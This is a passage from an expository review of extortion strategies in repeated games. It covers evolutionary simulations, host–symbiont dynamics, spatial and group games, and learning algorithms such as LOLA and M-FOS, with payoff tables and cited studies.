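| Always cooperate | Always defect | 64% |
| Always defect | Extortioner | 1% |
| Extortioners | Generous player | 48% |

Selection drives two of the steps, and neutral drift produces the other two. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen found the same pattern across the strategies in their model. Populations went from cooperation to defection through excessive altruism and returned through extortion.

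How long a population stays cooperative depends on how far it can drift before defection becomes advantageous. In the model with b = 3 and c = 1, the slope can be anywhere from −1/3 to 1, and full cooperation resists small mutations while the slope is above 1/(N − 1). This range covers 38% of the possible slopes in a population of three, 67% in a population of ten and 74% in a population of 100. The range that traps a population near universal defection shrinks correspondingly, from 62% to 33% and then 26%. Larger populations therefore leave defection sooner, relative to the time they spend cooperating.

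WSLS interrupts the cycle when b > 2c. An unconditional cooperator among WSLS players earns 0.5 from each of them, while they earn 2 from one another, so selection removes unconditional cooperators before they become common enough for defectors to invade. The population can still collapse, but only if defectors or other invaders spread far enough by chance or have an advantage of their own.

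## Extortion between two populations that adapt at different speeds

In a single population, the players who meet each other also copy each other. When the two sides of a game come from separate populations, players copy others on their own side. A seller, for example, deals with buyers but competes with other sellers, and looks for a better strategy by copying a more successful seller. Hilbe and colleagues give this example along with rulers and subjects, old and young, and hosts and their symbionts (organisms that live in close association with another species, often inside it).

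Separate populations remove the main weakness of extortion, because an extorting seller never plays another extorting seller. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, an extorting seller earns 2.29 per round from each buyer who always cooperates, whether 1% of sellers extort or all of them do. A large population therefore doesn't protect buyers from extortion. Buyers still do best by cooperating, which earns them 1.14 per round from each extorting seller. Hilbe and colleagues point out that membership of a separate population is also a signal that nobody can fake, which Adami and Hintze's self-recognising strategies needed.

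### The temptation to defect

Extortion can still collapse once it has led all buyers to cooperate unconditionally, because a seller who always defects then earns 3 per round from each buyer, more than any extortioner does. Other sellers copy the defector, and buyers lose 1 per round to each seller who has switched. When more than 8/15 of the sellers defect and the rest extort with χ = 2, a buyer who always cooperates loses more to the defectors than it gains from the extortioners. Buyers then do better by defecting too, and both sides end up earning 0.

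Extortioners can then drift back in, as they do among defectors in a single population. If they become common enough, buyers start cooperating again, which again makes defection the best strategy for sellers. Extortion can therefore appear in a large population of sellers, but it does not last when it arises this way.

### Slow hosts and fast symbionts

The temptation disappears if the other side reacts quickly enough. Suppose that each host has its own group of symbionts, which evolve through many generations during the host's life. A host that defects will soon have symbionts that defect too. The table shows what different host strategies earn before and after the symbionts adapt to them:

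| Host's strategy | Host's payoff from symbionts that always cooperate | Host's payoff once its own symbionts have adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3 | 0 |
| Extort with χ = 10 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| WSLS | 2.50 | 2 |
| Extort with χ = 2 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 |

Defection is the best strategy in the first column and extortion in the second. Which column matters depends on how much of a host's life passes before its symbionts adapt. A new host that inherits cooperative symbionts and always defects earns 3 until they stop cooperating and 0 afterwards. It does better than an extortioner with χ = 2 only if the symbionts keep cooperating for more than about three quarters of its life.

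Slow adaptation by the hosts would not be enough to sustain extortion. If all hosts shared one pool of symbionts, a host that switched to defection would meet symbionts adapted to its extorting neighbours and would earn 3 from them. Defection would therefore still spread among the hosts, but more slowly.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated this situation using a model from *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011). Each of 40 hosts played the repeated donation game with its own 20 symbionts. In both species, individuals with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaced a random member of its own species. A symbiont's offspring stayed with the same host, while a new host acquired its symbionts from other hosts. In 5% of births, a mutation slightly changed one of the four probabilities in the parent's memory-one strategy.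 All individuals began as unconditional cooperators, and the simulation ran for 2,000 host generations.

When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same speed, both ended up close to always defecting. When symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they did well at first by exploiting the cooperative hosts. The hosts then evolved extortion strategies, and the symbionts went back to cooperating. In the end the hosts averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2 per round, and the symbionts averaged close to zero. Hilbe and colleagues report that the hosts' surplus was more than ten times the symbionts'.

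These results come from graphs of one typical run at each speed. They show that a large enough difference in speed can reverse the outcome, but not how large it has to be or how much the result varies between runs.

### Misers

A similar result appeared eight years before Press and Dyson described extortion. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, let each side choose how much to cooperate, from 0 to 1, instead of choosing between two moves. A host's level of cooperation depended on its symbiont's. If full cooperation by the symbiont raises the host's level from H₀ to H₁, the symbiont pays c and gets back b(H₁ − H₀). It therefore gains by cooperating whenever

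$$H_1 - H_0 > \frac{c}{b}$$

A host can meet this condition with the least cooperation by giving nothing to a symbiont that defects and just over c/b to one that cooperates fully. Frean and Abraham call such a host a miser. With b = 3 and c = 1, it returns slightly more than a third of the cooperation it receives and earns about 2.67, while the symbiont earns almost nothing. Extortion gives the same payoffs in the limit of large χ.

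In simulations with 100 hosts and 25 symbionts per host, misers took over the host population and most symbionts came close to cooperating unconditionally. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. Occasionally a mutant host gave slightly too little. Its symbionts stopped cooperating, its payoff fell, and a competitor replaced it.

The result depended on hosts responding to each symbiont separately. When hosts responded to the average cooperation of all their symbionts, both sides soon defected, because a symbiont that stopped cooperating kept everything it would have given up by cooperating but shared the host's retaliation with all the others.

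Frean and Abraham also explain why real hosts might demand less. The closer a host gets to being a perfect miser, the less its symbionts have to gain by cooperating, so selection on them weakens and their strategies start to vary at random. A host therefore benefits from leaving them some reward. An extortioner with χ = 10, for example, leaves 0.26 per round to a symbiont that always cooperates.

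Legumes and the bacteria that fix nitrogen for them have been suggested as a possible example of such a relationship. These bacteria reproduce readily in soil, but most hardly reproduce inside the plant's root nodules. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that the plants' slower evolution caused the imbalance.

### The Red King effect

Hilbe and colleagues describe their result as an example of the Red King effect, in which the slower-evolving of two cooperating species gets the larger share of the benefits. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) introduced the name in *The Red King Effect* as a contrast to the Red Queen hypothesis that species evolving together must keep evolving quickly just to hold their position.

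Suppose that two partners each get a benefit of 2 if at least one of them is generous, and that generous partners split a cost of 1. If both are generous, each gets 1.5. If only one is, it gets 1 and its selfish partner gets 2. If neither is, both get nothing. The best response to a selfish partner is therefore to be generous, so their game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Two stable outcomes are possible, each with one species generous and the other selfish.

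In this game, members of either species do better to be selfish if more than two thirds of the other species are generous, and to be generous if fewer are. If both species start out mostly selfish, generosity spreads in both, but the faster species passes two thirds first, and the slower species then does better to be selfish. If both start out mostly generous, selfishness spreads in both, and the faster species ends up exploiting the slower one. The first kind of starting point is more common. When the difference in speed is very large, the slower species ends up exploiting the faster one from two thirds of all starting points, and the faster species exploits the slower one from the remaining third.

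Speed plays a different role in Bergstrom and Lachmann's game than in extortion. In their game, speed and the starting point both affect which of two existing stable outcomes the species reach. *From friend to foe and back* (2025) describes the same kind of influence in a model of species that can shift between helping and harming each other. In that model, the relative speed of evolution changes which starting points lead to each end point, but does not move the end points. In the extortion simulation, both runs started with everyone cooperating, and the difference in speed led to extortion instead of mutual defection.

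### When the faster side wins

The advantage in the Red King game depends on the two-thirds threshold. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) extended the game to groups of 20, in which one generous player is still enough to produce the benefit for everyone. This lowers the threshold from 67% to 6.3%. From most starting points, selfishness now spreads in both species at first, and the faster species becomes selfish first. With a very large difference in speed, the slower species would win from only about 6% of starting points. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also shift the advantage from one species to the other.

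Another objection is that the advantage of evolving slowly may not last, because chance can eventually move two species in a finite population out of a stable outcome. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, studied a family of games that includes the two-player game above. In that game, they confirmed that slower evolution helps at first, but over a much longer time the advantage went to the species with the larger population or under stronger selection, although both make evolution faster. The selfish species usually loses its advantage when some of its members become generous by chance and their strategy spreads, which happens more easily where selection is weak.

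In Veller and colleagues' model, generation time had almost no long-run effect. A species with shorter generations moves both into and out of stable outcomes more often, and the two effects cancel out when mutations are rare. This does not necessarily undermine the extortion result, which also comes from a difference in how quickly the two species reproduce. Veller and colleagues treat each species as a single well-mixed population whose members cannot adjust their behaviour to what a partner does. The model also leaves out a host's own symbionts and its threat to stop cooperating. The long run may also take too long to reach to matter in practice. In populations of 50, it began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations, and with strong selection the wait grows exponentially with population size.

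Genetic evidence doesn't settle the question either. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* (Rubin and Moreau, 2016) compared the genomes of three ant species that depend on a partnership with plants and four related species that do not. The partner species had higher rates of molecular evolution, which seems to contradict the idea that slow evolution is an advantage in such relationships. But Veller and colleagues caution that an advantage for a slowly evolving species does not mean that selection within the species favours slower evolution. An individual with a shorter generation time may leave more descendants even if the species as a whole would benefit more from evolving slowly.

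### Slow adaptation as commitment

Damore and Gore explain more generally when slow evolution helps. If each host has its own symbionts and they evolve much faster than the hosts, the long-run outcome is the same as in a game where the host moves first and the symbionts respond. Moving first helps the host when both sides can gain from the relationship, but hurts it when one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, a fast-evolving parasite has time to find a way past a host's fixed defence.

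Moving first would not help the host in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because its symbionts would do best to defect whatever it did. In the repeated game, the host's first move is in effect a complete rule for responding to the symbionts. If that rule is an extortion strategy, the symbionts face the same problem as Press and Dyson's adapting player does against a fixed opponent, and their best response is to cooperate.

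A companion chapter by Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), also called *The Red King Effect*, explains the advantage of slow evolution in terms of bargaining. A species that evolves slowly cannot quickly change its behavior, which lets it commit to threats. In the preprint of their study, Hilbe and colleagues write that extortioners have to be "stubborn" to have lasting success. An extorting host would gain by defecting against cooperative symbionts if the symbionts did not react. But the host cannot change its strategy during its lifetime, and any offspring that defects soon loses the symbionts' cooperation.

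Hosts don't need foresight for this to happen. Their payoffs already reflect how the symbionts have responded, so selection among hosts favours the strategies a far-sighted player would have chosen. In *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, Stein, Salvioli and colleagues (2023) study first movers that do have foresight, such as a fishery manager or a doctor treating a cancer that can evolve resistance. They find that the best policy is to anticipate and steer the other side's evolution, and that constant aggression, such as overfishing or always giving the maximum tolerable dose, is often the worst. Committing to the wrong strategy harms a host just as much. A host that always defects is as committed as an extortioner, but its symbionts adapt by giving it nothing.

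Adapting slowly therefore benefits a player whose fixed rule rewards its partners for doing what helps it, provided those partners adapt to that particular player before it changes. The player also benefits if its partners cannot leave. In Frean and Abraham's simulations, symbionts stayed with their host until it died. They compare symbionts that could leave to employees who can look for a better employer, at some cost and risk, and suggest that hosts would then benefit from making it harder to leave. The walls that legumes build around the bacteria in their root nodules may partly serve this purpose.

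## Recognition, networks and group games

Extortioners fail in a large mixed population because they earn nothing from one another. Hosts and symbionts avoid this problem because they belong to separate populations, and neither can pass as the other. Within one population, an extortioner could avoid it by recognising other extortioners and cooperating with them. Extortioners may also do better or worse if players meet only their neighbours, or if they play in groups instead of pairs.

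### Tagged strategies

Adami and Hintze worked out what happens when the users of a ZD strategy carry a tag, a mark that other players can see. Their example is the equalizer from their main study, which holds every opponent to 2 with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The tagged version cooperates with its own kind and plays the equalizer strategy against everyone else. In a population where the others always defect, the payoffs are:

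| | vs tagged equalizer | vs always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged equalizer | 3 | 0.75 |
| Always defect | 2 | 1 |

Without the tag, defectors would win from any starting mixture. With the tag, the outcome depends on the share x of tagged players. They earn more than defectors if

$$3x + 0.75(1-x) > 2x + (1-x)$$

which means that x must be above 20%.

The defectors might learn the same trick. Adami and Hintze's conditional defector defects against tagged players but cooperates with other conditional defectors:

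| | vs tagged equalizer | vs conditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged equalizer | 3 | 0.75 |
| Conditional defector | 2 | 3 |

The defectors now earn 3 from each other instead of 1, and this change alone raises the threshold to 9/13, or just over 69%. Most of the equalizer's advantage came from being the only strategy that could recognise other players using it.

An extortioner would gain more from a tag than an equalizer does, because it never gives a defector anything. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, tagged extortioners earn 2 from each other and 0 from defectors, who earn 0 from everyone, so two tagged extortioners are enough to outperform the defectors. They have no such advantage when rare against strategies that also cooperate with their own kind. They need to be more than half the population against conditional defectors, and more than 42% against WSLS players,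 who earn 2 from each other and give an extortioner only 0.84 each.

Defectors also benefit from copying the tag. If tagged players cooperate with everyone who carries it, a defector who fakes it gets 5 from each of them, while they get 3 from one another. Fakers then spread until the tag no longer indicates how its carrier will play, and the original users have to agree on a new one. The original users could instead retaliate against tagged players who defect, but then they would be judging others by their behaviour rather than by the tag.

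### Recognising a strategy by its moves

Players without tags can try to identify each other from how they play. According to Adami and Hintze, this requires a memory of more than one round, because a player has to make a distinctive sequence of moves and check the reply. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory doesn't help against a fixed memory-one opponent, but their proof covers a single match between two players. In a population, a longer memory can help a strategy by raising its score against copies of itself.

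Opponents can evolve longer memories too. Adami and Hintze expect mimics to appear that play enough like a ZD strategy to be spared, then exploit the players they have fooled. They compare the likely result to the arms race between hosts and parasites.

Recognition is of little use to a strategy that rarely meets copies of itself. Handshake opens with a fixed sequence of moves, cooperates with any player that opens the same way and defects against all others. In a tournament of 204 strategies run by Knight and colleagues, it won 87% of its matches but came last on points.

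The strategies at the top of that tournament were more flexible. To study them, Knight and colleagues developed a way to detect extortion from a record of moves, without knowing the player's rule. They count how often the player cooperated after each of the four outcomes, treat these frequencies as a memory-one strategy, and find the closest solution to the equations for extortion. The squared distance between the two measures how far the player's behaviour was from extortion. An exact test would be too strict, because chance distorts the frequencies. In one 20-round match, an extortioner with the probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) cooperated at the rates (1, 1/5, 3/8, 0), which do not satisfy the equations.

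A small distance is not enough to identify an extortioner. Always defect has an average distance of 0.06, not much more than the 0.02 of an extortioner with χ = 2. The fitted χ distinguishes them, since it is close to 2 for the extortioner and negative for always defect.

| Strategy | Rank by points | Matches won | Mutual defection | Average distance from extortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved strategy | 1st | 23% | 9% | 1.06 |
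| Tit for tat | 69th | 0% | 16% | 0.77 |
| Extortioner with χ = 2 | 200th | 85% | 65% | 0.02 |
| Always defect | 203rd | 93% | 80% | 0.06 |

Knight and colleagues found that the highest scorers behaved extortionately towards some of the weaker strategies but not towards each other. This ability to treat opponents differently came from training for high scores, not from deliberate design. In an earlier study of 164 strategies, the same group found that evolved strategies could recognise copies of themselves.

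This selective behaviour was associated with success in populations. When Knight and colleagues ran the replicator equation from equal shares of each strategy, only 39 strategies kept a share above 1%, and the two most common were the top two scorers. The survivors' play was typically far from extortion against most opponents and close to it against a few. A statistical model based on these distances from extortion accounted for 65% of the variation in the final shares. This is a correlation, and training for high scores may have produced both the flexibility and the success. Still, it supports Adami and Hintze's suggestion that extortion can benefit a strategy that chooses whom to extort.

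### Extortion between neighbours

On a network, players meet only their neighbours and usually copy only them, so players whose strategy spreads are soon surrounded by others using it. Adami and Hintze point out that this makes doing poorly against one's own strategy an even greater disadvantage, so networks should be a bad environment for extortioners.

Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, studied players who imitated their neighbours. They placed cooperators, defectors and extortioners on a square lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, and on a scale-free network, where a few players have very many. If conditions were good enough for cooperators to survive alongside defectors, extortioners died out. If not, cooperators died out first. The numbers of extortioners and defectors then drifted randomly, and defectors were more likely to take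 over because there were usually more of them by then. The results were the same when neighbours' offspring replaced players who died.

The outcome was completely different under myopic best response, in which a player considers a randomly chosen alternative strategy, compares what it and the current strategy would earn against the player's current neighbours, and nearly always keeps the better one. Szolnoki and Perc fixed b − c at 1, so the cost c rose with b. Cooperation disappeared at b = 1.09 without extortioners, but when extortioners with χ = 1.5 were added as a third option, both they and cooperators survived up to b = 2.

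The running example shows why. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, a player with four identical neighbours would earn:

| Neighbours | By cooperating | By extorting | By defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four extortioners | 4.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Four cooperators | 8 | 9.14 | 12 |
| Four defectors | −4 | 0 | 0 |

If players cannot defect, their best reply is to cooperate with extortioners and extort cooperators. They therefore settle into a checkerboard in which each extortioner has four cooperating neighbours and vice versa. Imitation would destroy this pattern, because a cooperator earning 4.57 would copy a neighbour earning 9.14 and end up extorting other extortioners.

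Defection also disrupts the checkerboard under best response. An extortioner surrounded by cooperators can raise its payoff from 9.14 to 12 by defecting, and its neighbours then have less reason to cooperate. Defection spreads locally until everyone there earns nothing. Extortioners then drift back in among the defectors, their neighbours gain by cooperating, and the cycle starts again. Extortioners also provide this escape from defection in mixed populations, but here it happens continually in different parts of the network.

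A second study by Szolnoki and Perc, *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), added tit for tat and WSLS. Under imitation, extortioners and unconditional cooperators always died out. WSLS took over the lattice when b was low and shared it with tit for tat and defectors when b was high. Under best response, WSLS again took over at low b. Above a certain value of b, defectors could invade WSLS, tit for tat and extortioners then drifted in among the defectors, unconditional cooperators followed, and all five strategies persisted. On scale-free networks, all five persisted at every b tested. Extortioners were much rarer than in the three-strategy model, and their extortion factor had little effect.

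### Players who are satisfied

Players can also protect the checkerboard by no longer looking for something better. *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma* (Wu and Rong, 2014) used a 201 × 201 lattice whose players compared their payoff with a fixed aspiration. A satisfied player nearly always kept its strategy, and a dissatisfied one was likely to switch to another at random.

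With b = 1.6, c = 0.6, χ = 1.5 and an aspiration of 0.3 per neighbour, extortioners in a checkerboard of extortioners and cooperators get 1.10 from each neighbour, and cooperators get 0.73. Both are satisfied, so the extortioners do not try defection even though it would earn them 1.60 per neighbour. In Wu and Rong's simulations with these values, cooperators were the most common and defectors the least common. At some moderate aspirations, defectors disappeared. When b was high and aspirations were higher, cooperators with even one or two defecting neighbours became dissatisfied, and defectors became the majority.

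Adding extortioners also made the results less dependent on whether players updated their strategies all at once or one at a time. With only cooperators and defectors, moderate aspirations favoured cooperation when all players updated at once, because clusters of defectors could switch to cooperation together. They reduced cooperation when players updated one at a time, because neighbours exploited a lone convert. With extortioners present, cooperation rose under both schemes.

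Wu and Rong describe extortion as evolutionarily stable, as do Szolnoki and Perc under best response, meaning that extortioners persist in the simulations. In the stricter sense used in evolutionary game theory, extortion is not stable in these models either, because a player surrounded by extortioners earns more by cooperating than by extorting. Wu and Rong's rule also keeps reintroducing every strategy as long as some players are dissatisfied.

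### When imitators keep extorting

Two more recent studies show that extortioners can sometimes persist even when players don't update their strategies by best response or aspirations. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, simulated 2,000 players in overlapping groups. Each player played in pairs with everyone in each of their groups, and a few belonged to very many groups. Players sometimes copied a neighbour with a higher total payoff, but never one with a lower total. With b = 2 and c = 1, extortioners coexisted with cooperators and defectors at χ = 2 and χ = 4.

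This differs from what Szolnoki and Perc found for imitation, even on scale-free networks. The two studies used different copying rules, and Shen and colleagues kept the cost at 1 while changing the benefit, b, so comparing the studies does not show what caused the difference. In Shen and colleagues' model, cooperators took over when b was 1.4 or less and became rarer as b rose, which is unusual because a higher benefit at the same cost makes cooperation more productive.

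In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied a lattice of 100 players in which neighbours competed to fill the place of anyone who died. They assumed very weak selection, rare mutation and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against unconditional cooperators alone, extortioners with χ = 4 made up 44% of the population in the long run, and their share approached one half as χ grew.

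The study then added the memory-one strategy that came fourth in Knight and colleagues' tournament, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). Chen and colleagues call it unbending because an extortioner gets less from it by demanding more. Raising χ from 2 to 10 increases an extortioner's payoff against an unconditional cooperator from 3.50 to 4.13, but lowers its payoff against the unbending strategy from 1.99 to 1.84. With all three strategies present, the share of extortioners with χ = 4 fell to 25%, and no extortion factor could raise it above 27.7%. Selection this weak keeps every strategy near an equal share, so these results show which strategies selection favours but not what the population would look like if payoffs mattered more.

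Together with the earlier simulations, this means that how players change strategy matters at least as much as the network. Szolnoki and Perc argue that best response is part of human behaviour. Organisms that inherit their strategies cannot use it, so the results in which extortion does poorly are more relevant to them.

### What an extortioner can enforce in a group

In many social dilemmas, people cannot reward or punish each partner separately. The standard model is the public goods game. Each of n players decides whether to contribute 1 to a common pool, and the total is multiplied by r and divided equally among all n, whether or not they contributed. Since r is greater than 1 but less than n, everyone gains if all contribute, but contributors each get back less than 1 from their own contribution.

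ZD strategies exist in this game too. An extortioner can make its surplus χ times the average surplus of the others. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, found that, unlike in the two-player game, χ often has an upper limit:

$$\chi \le \frac{r(n-1)}{r(n-1)-n}$$

The upper limit on χ is the value a player could achieve by never contributing while the other n − 1 players always do. That player gets r(n − 1)/n, and each contributor gets 1 less. In a large group, contributors benefit from each other's contributions, so one player can't reduce their payoffs by much. With r = 2, the highest possible χ is 4 in a group of three, 3 in a group of four and close to 2 in a very large group.

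There is no limit if r is at most n/(n − 1), because contributors then gain nothing while a defector exploits them. But the gains from cooperation are then small. In a group of ten, r could be at most 1.11, and full cooperation would earn each player at most 0.11. Equalizers face a tighter restriction. Pan and colleagues showed that a player can fix the others' total payoff only if r is at most n/(n − 2), which is 2 in a group of four and 1.33 in a group of eight.

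The guarantee is weaker in a group because it covers only the others' average, so an extortioner can finish behind one of its opponents. Suppose an extortioner with χ = 1.25 plays with one unconditional contributor and one defector, with r = 2. The extortioner contributes in 39% of rounds and earns 0.54. The others average 0.43, as the strategy requires, but the defector earns 0.93 and the contributor loses 0.07.

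The incentive to give in to extortion also weakens. A contribution returns r/n directly, and a lone extortioner can respond to it by raising its own rate of contribution by at most 1/(n − 1). If the other members do not react, the contributor gets back no more than

$$\frac{r}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-1}\right) = \frac{r}{n-1}$$

for each 1 it pays. With r = 2, contributing cannot pay in any group of more than three unless other members reciprocate too. This is the difficulty that Frean and Abraham's hosts had when they responded to the average behaviour of their symbionts: the reward for one player's cooperation goes to everyone.

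### Evolution in larger groups

In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (2015), Hilbe, Wu and colleagues studied how group size affects evolution in a population of 100. They formed groups at random, set r = 2, and let players imitate those with higher payoffs. Players could use always defect, always cooperate, an extortionate strategy or a generous one (both with χ = 1.25), or proportional tit for tat. Proportional tit for tat contributes with a probability equal to the share of the other group members who contributed in the last round.

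In groups of four, evolution worked much as it does in pairs. Generous players could not invade a population of defectors on their own, but they took over once extortioners or proportional tit for tat had drifted in. Unconditional cooperators then weakened the generous population, and defectors returned. In groups of eight, the population ended up with defectors or extortioners instead.

The first step out of defection still works in groups of any size, because an extortioner among defectors earns the same as they do. The problem comes later, when generous players have to keep defectors out. In the game with r = 2, a lone defector among three generous players with χ = 1.25 earns 0.69, less than the 1 that generous players earn from one another. Among seven generous players, it earns 1.20. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues showed that a defector gains whenever

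$$n > \frac{2\chi - 1}{\chi - 1}$$

which for χ = 1.25 means a group of more than six. The larger the group, the less generous its members can afford to be:

| Group size | Limit on χ for extortioners (r = 2) | Limit on χ for stable generosity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 1.17 |
| Very large | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Extortioners become more common in large groups, but not necessarily because extortion gives them higher payoffs. In a population of defectors and extortioners, nobody contributes and everyone gets a payoff of zero, so extortioners persist by drift. Shen and colleagues also found more extortion and less cooperation as they increased the group size from three to six, although their players could still respond to each partner separately.

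The pattern held when Hilbe, Wu and colleagues allowed every memory-one strategy, with r = 2.4. Average payoffs were close to the maximum in small groups and dropped in larger ones. The population spent more than 20% of its time near WSLS in groups of up to four, but 12% in groups of seven. The researchers could not test much larger groups because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of players.

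A player who never changes strategy also loses influence in a large group. In another set of simulations, where one player's strategy was fixed and the others adapted, the fixed player's payoff fell as the group grew, whatever its strategy. In groups of eight, the others ended up with much the same mix of strategies for nearly every strategy the fixed player used. Proportional tit for tat earned the fixed player more than extortion did, whereas in Press and Dyson's two-player game a fixed extortioner earns more from an adapting opponent than a fair player could.

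These results assume that r stays the same as the group grows, so each contribution benefits every member less. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which WSLS remained successful in large groups because r increased in proportion to n. They suggest that when r does not increase in this way, groups need institutions, alliances or separate dealings between pairs of members. Separate dealings would again let players reward or punish individuals, which an extortioner also needs to do to make cooperation worthwhile for an opponent.

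## Extortion against learning algorithms

A fixed extortioner does best against an opponent that adapts to it. In the simulations of hosts and symbionts, the adapting opponent was a fast-evolving population, but a single player or a computer program can also adapt by changing its strategy during the game to raise its own payoff.

### A learner that climbs its own payoff

In Press and Dyson's simulation with χ = 5 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner changed its strategy in small steps and always ended up cooperating fully. It then earned only 1.59 per round, while the extortioner earned 3.94.

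The learner gives in because each step towards cooperation pays. Suppose it starts by always defecting. Mutual defection is then the only outcome that occurs, so the only probability that matters is the learner's chance of cooperating after it. As this probability rises from zero, the learner's payoff rises at the rate

$$\frac{(T-S)(S+T-2P)}{(P-S)+\chi(T-P)}$$

which is 15/21, or about 0.71, in the simulation. A learner who cooperates 1% of the time after mutual defection therefore gains about 0.007 per round, and the extortioner gains five times as much. Once the learner cooperates now and then, the other three outcomes also occur, and its responses to them begin to matter. By the end the extortioner is ahead by 2.35 per round, but this does not slow the learner down, because it only compares its own payoff before and after each change.

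Press and Dyson had numerical evidence, but no proof, that a learner facing an extortioner always ends up cooperating fully. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) describes a later proof that every path of steadily rising payoffs leads the learner to full cooperation if S + T lies between 2P and 2R, as it does in every donation game. It also gives counterexamples outside this range.

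A learner can get stuck defecting against an extortioner. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, two players get a total of 5 when only one cooperates, less than the 6 they get when both defect. An extortioner's rule divides losses as well as gains in a fixed ratio, so a learner that starts to cooperate occasionally earns less than before. It therefore keeps defecting and earns 3 per round, although it would earn 3.56 if it always cooperated against an extortioner with χ = 2.

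Press and Dyson also considered a player who slowly changes strategy to steer a learner. By switching between equalizers, this player could give the learner a high score whenever the learner's last 1,000 moves had some chosen property. The learner would then come to behave that way, even if the behaviour had no other value in the game.

### When learning rules compete

The learner in Press and Dyson's simulation earns more by giving in than by defecting. This kind of learning works much less well when both players use it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated pairs of selfish learners in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learner began with a random memory-one strategy, repeatedly tried small changes to it, and kept a change if it earned a higher payoff against the opponent's current strategy. Only about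 6% of the 100,000 pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest in mutual defection.

McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A player using this rule mostly keeps strategy changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most pairs ended up cooperating if at least one player used this rule.

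The fair learner can lead a selfish one out of mutual defection. While both defect, their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. If it cooperates more often after the selfish learner does, the selfish learner gains by cooperating too. An extortioner uses the same incentive, but the fair learner's aim of equal payoffs stops it from taking a larger share. That aim also affects its response to extortion. In simulations against a fixed extortioner, selfish learners came to cooperate fully and fair learners did not.

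McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete under the replicator equation. The outcome depended on how many learning steps players had before their payoffs were compared. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over, because fair learners lost payoff by cooperating before their opponents had learned to reciprocate. With slightly more steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start took over. After about 60 steps, fair learning took over even from a small initial share.

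Selfish learning survived in some games where pairs of selfish learners already did well. In one of these, a version of the snowdrift game, the players' combined payoff is highest when one cooperates and the other defects. Selfish pairs usually reached that total. They often divided it unequally, but the replicator equation does not include inequality within pairs.

The study shows that selfish learning can lose to another rule, but it does not show that fair learning would beat every alternative. None of the rules tested was designed to extort. Players learn only in fixed pairs, so the population matters only when they change learning rules.

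### Shaping what the other player learns

Machine-learning researchers call a program a naive learner if it improves its own payoff while treating the other player's strategy as fixed. In opponent shaping, a program also accounts for how its play affects what the other player learns.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an influential version known as LOLA. A LOLA player chooses its next strategy by estimating its payoff after the opponent has taken one more learning step. If each player's strategy were a single number θ, and V were its expected payoff, player 1 would change its strategy in proportion to

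$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}$$

where η is the size of the opponent's learning step. A naive learner uses only the first term. The second multiplies how much player 1 gains when player 2's strategy changes by how much player 1 can alter the direction of that change. For example, if player 1 becomes more likely to return cooperation, player 2 has more to gain by cooperating, and its next learning step will go further in that direction.

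Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of players with memory-one strategies in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, subtracting 2 from every payoff. With the 2 added back, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. On this scale, two naive learners averaged 0.02 over 50 training runs, and two LOLA players averaged 0.94. The LOLA players' behaviour was consistent with tit for tat 81% of the time.

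LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained a program called M-FOS to maximise its total payoff while its opponent took 100 learning steps. M-FOS did not need to know how the opponent learned. It saw both players' current strategies, chose its own next strategy, and discovered by trial and error which choices paid off later. Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as the LOLA study, and adding 2 to their scores gives:

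| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
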